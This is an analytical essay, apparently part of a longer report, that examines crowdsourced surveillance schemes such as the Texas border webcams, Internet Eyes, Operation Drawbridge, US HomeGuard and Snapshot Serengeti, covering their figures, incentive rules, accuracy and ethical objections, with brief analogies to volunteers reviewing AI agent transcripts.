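Soon after the launch, Reay said that the site had produced 200,000 alerts in its first 48 hours. *Watch the Border 24/7, on Your Couch* (Koskela 2009) quotes the claim from an interview with France 24. Three weeks later, Reay told Grissom that viewers had sent about 1,500 e-mails in the first month. The two numbers cannot both be counts of alerts. The 200,000 were most likely hits, a measure of pages viewed. The site received 1,894,288 hits in its first four weeks, or about 135,000 every two days, and the opening days were probably busier than average.

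The coalition made a similar mistake in its year-end report when it counted nearly 40 million hits as 40 million people. One person can generate hundreds of hits. The Texas Tribune's *Broken Border, Part Four* (2009) instead used estimates of unique visitors from Compete, a company that measured web traffic. These fell from 12,000 in December 2008 to about 7,000 in March and 151 in September. BlueServo said that its own data showed growth, but would not release them.

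Compete's estimates were probably too low, since they leave too few visitors to account for nearly 125,000 registrations by June. The downward trend is more believable, because BlueServo's own totals imply that hits fell from about 6.2 million a month before mid-May 2009 to about 3.3 million a month afterwards. New registrations also slowed. A BBC article reposted in *PMC 2.0* (Matt, 2009) put the total at a little over 130,000 in December 2009, so only about 5,000 people had joined in six months.

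The gap between 26 arrests and 5,331 "interdictions" is harder to explain. The second figure comes from *The Virtual Watchers*, a project by Moll and the anthropologist Cédric Parizot, and covers 2008 to 2012. It appears to be the operator's own total, and the project does not define the term. The different periods explain only part of the gap. If arrests and referrals had continued at their first-year rate until 2012, they would have totalled about 1,900. The rest may be people who approached the border and turned back. *Patrol watches Texas-Mexico border* (Luscombe, 2009) reports that by March 2009 officials were already claiming 30 incidents in which "significant numbers" had done so. Unlike arrests, which police can check against their records, turn-backs are counted from somebody's interpretation of a distant figure on a screen.

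The same project reports 203,633 volunteers and almost a million hours of watching, or about five hours per volunteer and one interdiction for every 190 hours, even on its generous count of interdictions. It also gives the number of cameras as 200, the number originally planned. The Tribune's figure of 29 is much more likely, since 25 were available on Moll's own screen.

Sources differ on when the scheme ended. Moll cites a notice on its official Facebook page, dated 13 May 2012, that gave a lack of financial support as the reason. According to at least one later account, Perry's administration cancelled the funding in 2014. The 2012 date seems more reliable for the site's closure because it comes from an announcement made at the time.

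### Who watched

Moll joined a Facebook group for watchers in 2010, and later analysed three years of its conversations with Parizot. Their study includes 129 profiles, mostly of people between 30 and 80. The most active were over 50. Most of the active members were retired or unemployed and lived far from the border, in states such as Massachusetts and Colorado. Moll added in an interview in Garrett's *Children of Prometheus* (2019) that some were too ill to leave home. A couple of them said the site had saved their lives by making their days meaningful again.

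A small number of the discussion group's members stayed active from 2010 to 2013. They described themselves as ultra-conservative and revealed little else about their lives. The others took part for a few weeks or months and then left. Retention was presumably worse among all 203,633 volunteers, since people who join a discussion group about a website are probably keener than its average user. The discussion group's members may also have been older than the other volunteers. Reay said in early 2009 that the volunteers were mostly male but fairly evenly spread by age.

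Journalists also tended to find committed watchers. Bob Parker, a retired coastguard captain, spent up to eight hours a day on the site because he feared drug violence would spread north. Waller watched for about an hour each evening, and her other online hobby was a bald eagle tracking site. A salesman in New York enjoyed "playing border guard" with a bottle of beer. Robert Fehrenkamp, a truck driver in South Texas, said many people would love to work in law enforcement but could not, and the site let them feel they were doing something.

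The average visit was much shorter. West had seen reports that put it at about 10 minutes. That is probably too short for much of a vigilance decrement, but also too short for a typical visitor to see anything happen. Jennifer King, a Berkeley researcher who had studied surveillance cameras, guessed many people watched for three minutes and found it dull. Moll thought the site held people's interest because it resembled a video game. Members of the Facebook group sometimes organised "raids", when several of them watched one camera together and reported what they saw. This could have helped them catch more crossings, but their alerts about the same event were not independent judgements.

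Unlike the Texas scheme, American Border Patrol, a private group in Arizona, let only trained, registered members watch its cameras. They worked 30-minute shifts and phoned the Border Patrol directly. Luscombe puts the group's costs at $100,000. Its members claimed to have repelled thousands of people, but that figure is as hard to verify as the Texas turn-backs, so it is unclear whether training and short shifts produced better results.

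### Deterrence and extra eyes

When the arrest figures came out, Perry's office said arrests had never been the goal. Cesinger argued that the cameras prevented crime because criminals knew people were watching. She admitted nobody could measure this effect, but said taxpayers would "get" the concept. Reay said crime had fallen along the border partly because of the cameras, but told Sutter he could not cite statistics to support this.

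Deterrence is a reasonable aim, but a lack of arrests can't show that the cameras achieved it, because a camera that scared off every smuggler and a camera that nobody noticed would both produce none. Crime might also have fallen for other reasons. The state had spent more than $110 million on border security since 2005, and a weak economy was reducing illegal immigration.

Cesinger was probably wrong that deterrence could not be measured. King and her colleagues had recently studied 71 cameras in San Francisco and found that property crime dropped while violent crime did not. Texas could have compared crossings near its cameras with crossings on similar stretches of border, before and after installation. It would also have needed to check whether people had started crossing elsewhere, as Stephen Legomsky, a law professor who specialises in immigration, expected. They could have done so easily,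 because the 1,200-mile border had only 17 cameras, or about one every 70 miles.

The deterrence argument also gives little reason to recruit a crowd. Smugglers fear a camera only if they think someone may be watching, and they cannot tell whether that is a deputy, a thousand volunteers or nobody. The scheme's operators hid the cameras and kept their locations secret, so to be deterred, smugglers would have had to fear being watched anywhere along the border.

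The claim about extra eyes is easier to check. Volunteers watched 25 cameras for a total of almost a million hours over three and a half years, an average of about 1.3 people per camera at any moment. Cesinger had spoken of many thousands. Still, even one volunteer was an improvement if the camera would otherwise have gone unwatched. The benefit to the police depended on what the volunteer noticed and whether a deputy had time to respond.

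### The ethical objections

Civil liberties groups worried that the site would encourage vigilantes. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union imagined a viewer who thought he saw an illegal immigrant and jumped into his truck with a gun. Security Today found no reports of this by June 2009, and the cameras' secret locations would have made vigilantism harder. The Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund also warned of racial profiling.

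Reay insisted that the scheme targeted crime and that the media had misinformed people by linking it to immigration. This is hard to accept because the grant's targets included 4,500 immigration referrals. In the first year, viewers' reports led to about 27 times as many referrals as arrests. Any assessment of the scheme should therefore consider its effects on migrants as well as on smugglers.

Koskela, a social scientist at the University of Helsinki, objected more broadly that adding observers does not make observation more just, because what people see in an ambiguous picture depends on what they already believe. Koskela thought volunteers motivated mainly by patriotism would probably see a threat in anyone who looked like an outsider, and so help exclude people who were already unwelcome. The paper is theoretical and appeared within months of the relaunch, before much evidence about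 the watchers was available.

Later evidence partly supports the argument. At least one message contained a slur, most members of the Facebook group shared conservative views, and Moll found that viewers had reported US citizens near the border. But many captions were instructions to report anyone in the area, so a volunteer who followed them would have reported people of every background, and the pictures were often too poor to show much about a person. Even so, a mistaken report could lead a deputy to stop a rancher or hiker. The coalition published no count of such stops, although Reay described one early alert that led to a search, which found no wrongdoing.

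Moll was also concerned about the volunteers. She thought the site turned surveillance into a game and drew ordinary people into unpaid police work without making them think about its consequences. It also exposed some of them, because many members of the Facebook group had public profiles with details of their lives, while the people on camera were mostly anonymous. Moll learned this by creating a profile to infiltrate the group and later copying its conversations. This raises its own privacy problem, although the published project changed names and pictures.

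Critics in Texas saw the scheme mainly as politics. State senator Eliot Shapleigh, a Democrat, accused Perry of pandering to anti-immigrant voters, and Koskela thought the site partly served to market the sheriffs. Mark Krikorian, whose organisation favours tighter immigration limits, thought the first $2 million had been worth spending but doubted that a second $2 million would be. In a later article, which Hull quotes in a university case study, Koskela suggested that an automated system would probably have worked better but would not have given an anxious public the sense that it could "do something". Texas police later ran a separate camera system, Operation Drawbridge, which they credited with more than 29,300 apprehensions in 2014, according to Columbia Gorge News.

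## Internet Eyes and paid viewing of shop cameras in Britain

Anyone could join the Texas scheme under a false name, and viewers lost nothing by sending a mistaken report. Internet Eyes, a British company that opened its website in October 2010, tried to prevent both problems. It checked viewers' identities, charged them a fee, scored their alerts and promised to remove people who were repeatedly wrong. Each month, the viewer who did most to catch shoplifters could win up to £1,000.

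### The business

Tony Morgan, the founder, ran a bed and breakfast in Devon. Toeniskoetter reports in *Smile! You're on camera* (2016) that Morgan had noticed people surfing the web aimlessly while shops lost money to thieves, and thought the web surfers could help the shops. Many small shops had cameras but nobody free to watch them. One shopkeeper, Kamlesh Patel, had 16 cameras and connected four to the service, according to a news report that the blogger iamhandsome94 reposted in *Who is watching you on CCTV?* (2010).

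Viewers watched up to four live pictures at once. When something looked suspicious, they clicked to see an enlarged still and clicked again to send an alert, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. The shopkeeper received a text message with a picture, and could confront the person, call the police or do nothing. As in Texas, viewers only spotted and reported suspicious activity. But here the shopkeeper alone judged the alert, decided what to do and responded, and was already in the shop, so an alert was less likely to be held up between offices or arrive too late. The shopkeeper also rated each alert, which gave viewers the feedback the Texas watchers lacked.

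Early reports give different prices for shops. In 2009, The Register's *CCTV website recruits video vigilantes* put the price at £20 a month, while Rediff's *Internet game to allow players view CCTVs, report crime* (2009) put it at £20 a week per camera. At the launch, Morgan told the American radio station WNYC that shops would pay £75 a month from January. Viewers paid £1.99 a month or £12.99 a year, and Morgan expected 3,000 of them within weeks.

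By March 2011, 34 businesses had signed up, according to North Norfolk News' *Shopkeeper backs out of using Internet Eyes system*. If each paid £75 a month, together they brought in £2,550 a month, while 3,000 viewers on the annual fee would have brought in about £3,250 a month. The company may therefore have depended at least as much on its viewers as on the shops.

### Keeping out the wrong viewers

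Internet Eyes originally planned to let people watch for free. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked the company to charge viewers so that it could check their details and discourage voyeurs, according to Shah's BBC report, *CCTV site Internet Eyes hopes to help catch criminals*. The company also agreed to admit only adults.

Internet Eyes hired 192business to check applicants' identities by comparing their names, addresses and dates of birth with the electoral roll, credit records and lists of known fraudsters, terrorists and money launderers (Retail Technology's *Public CCTV monitoring service launches* (2010)). These checks would catch many people who gave a false name, but would reveal little about whether someone who gave their real name wanted to gawp at shoppers or help a thief.

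Other rules stopped viewers from choosing whom they watched. The site assigned cameras at random, did not say where they were and changed them every 20 minutes. Without these rules, a viewer could have waited for a particular person to appear. A commenter on *Crowdsourcing Surveillance*, a 2010 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, talked of watching the shops an ex-wife used and reporting her. The company also promised not to show viewers any shops in their own area, where they might recognise a neighbour.

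Switching viewers between cameras may have helped them stay attentive, since brief interruptions reduced the decline in attention in some vigilance experiments. But it gave them little time to learn what was normal in a particular shop. Hiding the shops' locations was also difficult because shops and the people in them are often recognisable, as Schneier points out.

### When it paid to press the button

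Internet Eyes used points to discourage careless alerts. According to Rediff, the rules announced in 2009 gave viewers three points for spotting an actual crime and one for a suspected crime, and took points away if the shopkeeper rejected the alert. *Eye-Spy*, a note on the plan by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also mentions lost points and a "3 strikes" rule.

The rules may have been more lenient by the launch. Morgan told WNYC that an unfounded alert would earn nothing, and mentioned no deduction. The viewer would receive a caution after five unrewarded alerts in a row, and the company would remove them after three more. *Crowdsourcing and cloudsourcing CCTV surveillance* (Schafer, 2013) still lists lost points as part of the scheme. None of these sources gives the number of points viewers lost for a false alarm.

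Suppose a correct alert earns a viewer three points and a false one loses one point. A viewer who thinks the probability of a crime is *p* will earn an average of 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, points by pressing the button, which is a gain when *p* is above 25%. With no deduction, the viewer would gain on average at any probability above zero, and with a deduction of three points, only above 50%. An operator can therefore use the size of the deduction to influence how sure viewers are before they raise an alert.

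The single point for a suspected crime weakens that influence. If shopkeepers gave that point for half of the alerts that turned out not to be crimes, these points would cancel the deductions for the other half, and viewers would again gain by sending an alert however unlikely a crime seemed. The threat of removal was also mild, because someone whose alerts earned points a quarter of the time would have only a 10% chance of failing eight times in a row.

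The company planned to allow viewers three alerts a month to discourage frivolous reports, and a reporter for Vice who joined the site found that it allowed only "a handful". A cap raises the threshold for reporting, because even a correct alert uses up a chance to report something more certain later. A viewer who expects to see ten suspicious incidents in a month should save the three alerts for the ones they are most sure of, even if all ten are above 25%. If unused alerts expire, the threshold falls back towards 25% near the end of a quiet month.

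The cap also limits sabotage. In the earlier example, 200 saboteurs sent 20,000 false alerts a day. If each could send three a month, they would send only about 20 a day between them. However, the most accurate viewers could send no more alerts than the worst ones, and a viewer who had used up the month's allowance could not report a robbery.

These calculations assume that viewers try to maximise their average points, but a prize for only the top scorer changes their incentives. A viewer who is two points behind on the last day of the month has good reason to send an alert that is unlikely to score, while the leader has reason not to send any. Most viewers had little hope of winning. Split among 3,000 people, the £1,000 prize comes to 33p each a month, a sixth of the monthly fee.

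Viewers also competed to report incidents first. Several people could watch the same camera, but TechRadar's *New site offers cash for online CCTV snooping* quotes the company's website as saying that "only the first notification gets through". A viewer who waited to be sure risked losing the points to somebody quicker. This arrangement catches more incidents but also produces more false alarms. Suppose five people independently judge each transcript in the earlier AI example, and any one of them can trigger an alert. They would catch nearly every harmful transcript, but would wrongly flag 9.6% of the harmless ones instead of 2%, and precision would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%.

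The company also paid a little for watching. *And Finally* (2010), in the activist newsletter SchNEWS, gives rates of 50p for 30 hours in a month and £1.50 for 60 hours, or about 2p an hour. Paying by the hour rewards people for leaving the page open. One viewer, Robert Stevenson, said he had the site "running in the background" while he used other programs, and watched out of the corner of his eye. *Spying on people for fun and profit*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, suggested mixing in footage of past crimes as tests and paying viewers who reacted. It warned that this could make viewers think crime was more common than it was.

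### The clip on YouTube

When Internet Eyes launched, Charles Farrier of the campaign group No CCTV warned that viewers would copy the footage and upload it. SCL's *CCTV and Privacy* (2011) reports that in January 2011 the ICO received a complaint about a YouTube clip that showed an identifiable shopper, apparently posted by an Internet Eyes viewer. According to Pinsent Masons' *CCTV footage-watching website must encrypt streams, says ICO*, the person in the clip had complained and was only shopping.

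The ICO found that Internet Eyes had not encrypted the pictures it sent to viewers. The company had also kept no full record of who watched what, so it could not tell which viewer had posted the clip. On 18 May 2011 it agreed to:

- encrypt the pictures it sent to viewers;
- keep an audit trail of viewers' activity;
- carry out proper checks on registered viewers;
- by 31 July, stop viewers from seeing cameras in their own postcode or in any postcode district within 30 miles.

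ICO staff then made spot checks in several shops, visited the company's office and said they were satisfied so far. The demand for proper checks is surprising because the company had announced identity checks seven months earlier. Either those checks had not covered every viewer or the ICO thought them inadequate.

If a viewer posted the clip, encryption would not have prevented the leak, because the company had given that person access to the pictures. An audit trail cannot stop someone from filming a screen either, but it can help identify them afterwards, which may deter viewers who know about it. If several people were watching the same camera, the audit trail would only narrow down the suspects.

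Campaigners thought the ICO should have closed the site. Privacy International and No CCTV obtained internal ICO messages in which a staff member suggested that the office "bury" the story in other news. Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner's office conspired to "bury" negative news story* calls this a deliberate cover-up. The messages suggest the ICO wanted to avoid publicity, but they do not show that closing the company would have been proportionate after one complaint about a clip.

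Schafer sees a deeper legal problem. A shop may let people who work on its behalf process its footage but may not publish it, and this distinction means little when almost anyone can join the workforce with a click. A company that showed agent transcripts to a large pool of volunteers would face a similar problem, because transcripts can contain customers' names, messages and files.

### Prejudice, voyeurism and diversions

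The ICO's code of practice said that appropriately trained staff should monitor cameras, whereas Internet Eyes was open to the public. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that Farrier asked what would happen if a racist sent an alert for every person of colour on screen. The cap and the threat of removal would soon limit anyone that blatant.

Subtler prejudice is harder to catch. The Practical Ethics post predicted that viewers would pay more attention to dark-skinned shoppers. A viewer who watched only those shoppers, but reported only real thefts, would earn full points while white shoplifters went unnoticed. Viewers might also report behaviour they disapproved of, such as a gay couple kissing. According to the post, trained operators are probably no less biased, so this is partly an objection to camera surveillance in general.

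James Welch, legal director of the civil liberties group Liberty, expected the monthly contest to lead to shopkeepers accosting innocent people. Morgan stressed that the shopkeeper decided how to respond to an alert. That protects shoppers only if the shopkeeper can tell a correct alert from a mistaken one, and a single still image may not show whether somebody put an item back or later paid for it.

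Morgan replied to the charge of voyeurism that voyeurs could already use hundreds of public webcams, and that Internet Eyes viewers saw only the tops of people's heads. The YouTube clip showed that viewers sometimes saw more. Critics also thought the scheme would damage relations between ordinary people. *Creating a society of armchair snoops* (Hayes, 2010) argued that people would be less willing to help a shopkeeper if they thought an anonymous viewer would do it for them. Morgan answered that some people, especially the elderly, were too frightened to report a thief in person.

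A reader of the Practical Ethics post raised the further problem that an accomplice could send a false alert about the cereal aisle while a thief emptied the drinks shelf. Morgan told WNYC that if a thief distracted the shopkeeper, somebody would still be watching. That would help more against a distraction inside the shop than against a false alert that sent the shopkeeper to the wrong aisle.

Assigning camera feeds at random gave some protection against accomplices. Toeniskoetter reports that the site had 160 feeds in its early days. An accomplice who saw four at a time, changing every 20 minutes, would have waited about 13 hours on average for the right one. It would be easier for an accomplice to watch a theft and not report it, and Schneier saw no obvious way to discourage this.

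### What the viewers caught

Internet Eyes does not appear to have published how many alerts were right or how many thefts its viewers missed. The nearest thing to a detection figure comes from Jinx Hundal, who connected three Budgens supermarkets in Norfolk in March 2011. In just over a week he received 12 alerts, one of which was "successful", a term North Norfolk News does not define. That is a precision of 8%, but with so few alerts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 40%. If each false alarm carried a one-point penalty, the viewers who sent those alerts would have lost eight points overall.

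Hundal abandoned a planned six-month trial because customers were uneasy that members of the public were watching them. Eleven false alarms in a week across three shops do not make much work, and he did not give them as his reason.

Issues Online's *Crowdsourcing crime prevention*, an undated profile, says that more than 8,000 subscribers spotted around 30 suspicious events a day at more than 100 locations. Toeniskoetter puts the early number of viewers at just over 4,000. With either figure, the average viewer sent an alert less than once every four months, so the cap probably affected few people. If one alert in 12 was right, as in Norfolk, viewers would have spotted a theft at each location about once every 40 days. At £75 a month, the service would have cost roughly £100 per theft detected. This estimate combines figures from different years and leaves out deterrence, which Morgan called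 the whole point of the service.

Some shopkeepers reported successes. Arul Masilamany, who ran a shop in Chigwell, said the service had caught a trusted customer stealing tea bags, according to Convenience Store, a trade magazine. By then the company had cut the top reward to £250 a month. It had also let shopkeepers replay the video from just before each alert, which should have made their ratings more reliable.

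The Vice reporter spent a month watching mostly sweet aisles, and one photo booth. The pictures were often too blurred to show whether somebody was pocketing a tin, and the reporter suspected that some footage was old and looped. The article is comic and its writer already disliked the scheme, so it is weak evidence of what most viewers saw. Still, even an attentive viewer would have missed thefts in pictures that poor. Schneier thought the task itself was too hard for amateurs, and preferred US HomeGuard, a proposal in which viewers would only have to say whether a picture contained a person or vehicle.

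Barbara Morrow, a retired shop manager in Northern Ireland, had a much happier experience. She was 80 in 2016 and watched for about five hours a day. She earned between nothing and $125 a month, or at most about 80 cents an hour. She told Toeniskoetter that she just liked catching shoplifters.

By then the site had only about 240 users and a couple of dozen shops, all in Brazil. Toeniskoetter reports that criticism from civil liberties groups had affected the business. Morgan hoped to rebuild it with software that would flag suspicious activity for viewers to check. It is unclear when, or whether, the company closed.

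### Other British schemes

According to a Virginia Tech class summary, the surveillance researcher Daniel Trottier has discussed Internet Eyes alongside BlueServo, the company behind the Texas site, and Facewatch, a British service for sharing camera images. After the London riots of 2011, police used a Facewatch phone app to ask the public to name people in 2,800 images. Police had already selected the images, so users had to recognise a face rather than watch for a crime. Schafer also describes an earlier pilot in Shoreditch, in east London, where residents could watch street cameras on a television channel.

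British shops have since turned to software and specialists. Facewatch now sells facial recognition to retailers. At the pharmacy chain Boots, security specialists in a central monitoring room watch live pictures from a shop after its staff press an alarm, according to Surrey's police and crime commissioner. The specialists can speak to a suspect through the shop's loudspeakers. The first alert therefore comes from people in the shop, who can see far more than a remote viewer with four small pictures.

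## Camera projects that filter images, test viewers or combine their answers

The Texas border site and Internet Eyes asked untrained people to watch live video and decide what looked suspicious. Other camera projects have given viewers an easier job. Operation Drawbridge, which followed the Texas site, uses motion sensors to choose the pictures its staff see. US HomeGuard, an American proposal from 2003, would have paid members of the public to answer one question about each photo and tested them as they worked. Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife survey in Tanzania, shows each picture to many volunteers and combines their answers.

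### Operation Drawbridge

The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state's police agency, spent more than a year testing 20 to 30 motion-triggered cameras near the border. Its director, Steve McCraw, credited them with about 150 apprehensions in 2011, according to the Associated Press article *State Adds New Camera Tool To Border Security* (2011). DPS launched the full programme with the Border Patrol and border sheriffs in January 2012, four months before the public site closed.

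The cameras are modified wildlife cameras that cost about $300 each and stand on private farms and ranches. When something moves, the camera sends a picture to a DPS operations centre. Staff there and at the Border Patrol check the picture for signs of crime, and DPS then phones nearby agents, as Cook, Flores and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Department of Public Safety Along the Texas-Mexico Border*.

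In 2014 the cameras detected 58,238 people and led to 29,361 apprehensions, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Operation Drawbridge Helps Detect, Interdict Drug and Human Smuggling on Texas-Mexico Border* (2015). Officers therefore caught about half of the people detected, a share that reflects how well patrols responded more than how well anyone watched. The hit rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many people walked past unseen. Nor can precision, because the department does not appear to have published how many pictures showed only cattle or blowing grass.

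Benning reports in *Impact of Texas Border Surge Is Pretty Limited* that by autumn 2015 Drawbridge had more than 1,200 cameras, had cost $4.4 million and had contributed to 64,812 apprehensions. That is about $68 per apprehension, compared with about $6,400 per person arrested or referred in the public scheme's first year. Neither figure appears to include the wages of the officers who responded.

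Nobody can tell from Texas whether trained staff watch better than volunteers, because the state changed too many things at once. When Drawbridge replaced the public with staff, it also replaced continuous video with still pictures, and a message to a sheriff's office with a phone call to a patrol. It used far more cameras, and operated in different places and years.

The number of cameras may explain much of the difference. In about seven months, the public scheme's 17 cameras led to roughly 311 arrests and referrals, or 18 per camera. If Drawbridge already had 1,200 cameras in 2014, each led to about 24 apprehensions over a full year. It may have had far fewer, in which case each led to more, but DPS would not tell Benning how the network had grown. Drawbridge has a clearer advantage on price. It had spent about $3,700 per camera by 2015, whereas the public scheme's grants came to about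 $138,000 per camera.

The agency's counts are also hard to interpret. DPS has described the cameras' detections as people, smuggling events and "criminal exploitations" of the border, although one event can involve several people. Claims Journal (2013) listed a 31% fall in camera detections among the results of a three-week police operation, but DPS later presented large numbers of detections as a success. A fall could mean that fewer people crossed, that cameras broke or that staff missed crossings.

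McCraw had said the cameras would let people "grade our homework". Before Texas sent extra troopers and soldiers to the Rio Grande Valley in mid-2014, 48% of detections led to an apprehension. Over the next 14 months, about 40% did. DPS objected that these figures covered the whole border, but by its own count the rate also fell in the valley, from 50% to 46%. It then began counting people who turned back to Mexico, which raised the valley's rate to 62% in September 2015. Turn-backs are harder to verify than apprehensions, which was also true in the public scheme.

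Drawbridge grew to about 5,500 cameras in 2021 and 9,500 in March 2026. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Texas Border Security* (2021) lists 151,175 camera detections in 2019, 115,497 in 2020 and 251,552 in the first half of 2021, but gives no apprehension figures for the same periods. From March 2025 to March 2026 the cameras detected nearly 23,000 people, The Center Square reports, after illegal crossings had fallen by more than 95%. Detections per camera dropped from about 46 in six months to between two and three in a year. Wind and cattle presumably set off each camera as often as before, so staff now look for fewer people among a similar number of empty pictures per camera. The prevalence effect suggests that staff will miss a larger share of those people.

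### One question and planted photos

Jay Walker, founder of the travel website Priceline, designed US HomeGuard after the attacks of September 2001 to protect sites such as power plants, reservoirs and airports. Its cameras would watch only places where nobody should be. Anyone in the picture would be worth checking, so viewers would not have to judge whether somebody looked suspicious.

Reason's *Home Defense* (2003) describes the design. Webcams placed every 100 feet would take photos, and software would discard those in which nothing had changed, leaving fewer than one in a thousand. Each remaining photo would go to three "spotters", ordinary people working from home, who would answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether they saw a person or vehicle. If any said yes, a dozen or more other spotters would see the photo and pictures from nearby cameras. If they confirmed the sighting, trained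 staff would take over and could question the intruder through a loudspeaker. Walker said all this could happen within 30 seconds.

The design also made sabotage difficult. Spotters would not know where a photo came from, so an accomplice could not choose which site to watch. If one spotter in 100 were an accomplice who always answered no, all three spotters would be accomplices for only one photo in a million. Someone who always answered yes would waste other spotters' time, but one person's yes would not be enough to send a guard.

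Walker planned to catch inattentive spotters by mixing test photos in with the real ones. As many as one photo in ten might be a test, such as a picture of a reservoir with a masked man airbrushed in (Konrad, 2003, *Priceline.com founder envisions a nation of Web cam watchers guarding homeland*). A spotter who failed to report the man would lose three minutes' paid work and have to pass several more tests before continuing.

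This rule would be harsh if the traps were difficult. A spotter who caught 80% of them would miss one in about every 50 photos. At five seconds a photo, they would be suspended for three minutes after about every four minutes of work. The traps would therefore need to be easy enough for almost any attentive person to catch. Easy traps can test whether a spotter is looking at the screen, but not whether they would notice a well-hidden intruder.

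Gary Lauder, an investor who heard Walker's pitch, thought a computer would probably do better than people. A fire captain in San Jose feared that false alarms could quadruple his department's calls. Schneier, in *The Difficulty of Surveillance Crowdsourcing*, preferred HomeGuard to Internet Eyes but acknowledged that nobody had good data on whether spotters worked better than motion sensors. He saw a role for spotters only until image recognition improved. Image recognition has since improved greatly, so a company would have little reason to pay people for this task today.

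HomeGuard never had a field trial. Walker's company built a prototype and offered the system to the government for $1. In late 2003 the Department of Homeland Security asked the company to design a trial, but then took no formal action, according to Reason's *Dropping Our Guard*. An official said informally that it would cost too much. Walker gave up after spending $2 million or $3 million, plus staff time.

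His company ran a crude test of the existing guards, almost by accident, when it sent men in hooded outfits with large black satchels to pose for sample pictures at 70 or more sensitive sites. The company said nobody challenged them, but it had an obvious interest in showing that security was poor.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports already use seeded tests routinely. Software known as threat image projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags and measures screeners' performance. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

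Screeners caught 88% of the projected threats at an airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). To find out whether the threats looked real, the researchers asked 51 screeners there to rate a sample of 600 images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of images of bags.

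Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. But the unrealistic images can explain only part of the 88%, because even if screeners caught every one of them, they must have caught about 82% of the others. Even the 82% may differ from the hit rate for real bombs, since the screeners had rarely seen real bombs and so could not easily compare them with the fakes. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

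Seeded tests could greatly reduce the average wait of 500 hours between targets in the earlier example of volunteers checking AI agents. If one transcript in ten were a test, a volunteer would see a target every half hour but spend a tenth of the reading time on tests. There would also be more than 1,000 fake incidents for every real one. A volunteer who learned to recognise the fakes could get an almost perfect score while missing every real incident.

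### Snapshot Serengeti

From 2010 to 2013, researchers collected 1.2 million sets of one to three photos from 225 motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park. More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones classified them online, as Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015) report in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*. They made 10.8 million classifications, an average of about 160 each.

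The volunteers reported animals in only 27% of the sets. Heat or moving vegetation had triggered the rest, even though the researchers had set the sensors to low sensitivity. A motion sensor can therefore remove much of the empty footage and still leave people with mostly empty pictures.

Volunteers received a short tutorial but no formal training or test. They chose from 48 species and groups, and could narrow the list by features such as the shape of an animal's horns. The site offered no "I don't know" button, because people in an early trial had overused it. It normally stopped showing a picture set when one of these things happened:

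- the first five viewers all answered "nothing here";
- ten viewers in total answered "nothing here";
- ten viewers gave the same species or combination of species;
- viewers had named species 25 times without reaching that level of agreement.

This rule gives difficult pictures more viewers. One picture of a spotted hyena needed 14 viewers because four of them thought it was a warthog, a jackal or a wildcat. A picture of an impala went to 25 viewers, who named six species. Impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik received five votes each, so the software's tie-break seems to have produced the correct final answer.

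The combined answers matched experts' answers for 96.6% of 4,149 sets. In a later analysis, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) left out pictures that seemed to contain several species and found 97.9% agreement. Single volunteers were right about 85% of the time. A single expert agreed with the expert consensus 96.6% of the time, so the volunteers together did slightly better than one expert.

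Volunteers generally missed rare species more often than common ones, and also reported them wrongly more often. In the expert sample, a combined answer of "giraffe" was always right, but "jackal" was right about 70% of the time and "aardwolf" only half the time. Some rare but distinctive-looking animals, such as porcupines, caused no trouble. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people have fewer chances to learn what rare animals look like and are especially eager to report one. This eagerness could cause problems in AI oversight too, if volunteers join in the hope of finding something dramatic.

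Accuracy for civets, genets and striped hyenas remained low even with 30 viewers. Such species are difficult because they are rare. The combined answers named a civet in only 37 of about 320,000 sets with animals, so if viewers collectively mistook one in 20,000 other animals for a civet, 16 of the 37 would be wrong.

Disagreement among volunteers was a good sign that their combined answer might be wrong. The researchers scored disagreement from 0, when everyone named the same species, to 1, when votes were spread evenly. The combined answer was right for 99.8% of pictures that scored below 0.5, but for only 71% of those above 0.75. They recommend sending disputed pictures to experts, so that a small staff could concentrate on a small part of the collection. This method would miss pictures that nearly everyone misidentified in the same way.

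The expert check also covered only pictures in which volunteers had reported an animal, so it could not show how often five people in a row had missed one. Results from Wildwatch Kenya, a similar project, suggest that such misses could be a serious problem. In *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches*, an expert found one of six kinds of animal in 12,197 of the project's pictures, and the volunteers' combined answers were right for 75.7% of these. They marked 55% of the gazelle pictures as empty. When volunteers did notice an animal, they usually named it correctly.

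How well volunteers do seems to depend a lot on the picture. Volunteers wrongly marked 27% of pictures as empty at one Kenyan site and 9.6% at the other. *Is that a Duiker or Dik Dik Next to the Giraffe?* (2021), an analysis of six related projects, also found that poor image quality and complex scenes made it harder for volunteers to classify pictures confidently. If one viewer misses a gazelle because it is only a few pale dots in long grass, the next will probably miss it too.

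### What a second and third viewer add

Showing the same item to several people and combining their answers is called redundancy. Suppose three people read each transcript in the earlier AI example, and the company treats it as flagged if at least two of them flag it. Each person still catches 80% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, the combined rates are:

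hit rate = (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 89.6%

false alarm rate = (3 × 0.02² × 0.98) + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

In each line, the first term is the chance that exactly two people flag the transcript, and the second is the chance that all three do. The combined judgement is better on both measures, and false alarms fall by about 94%.

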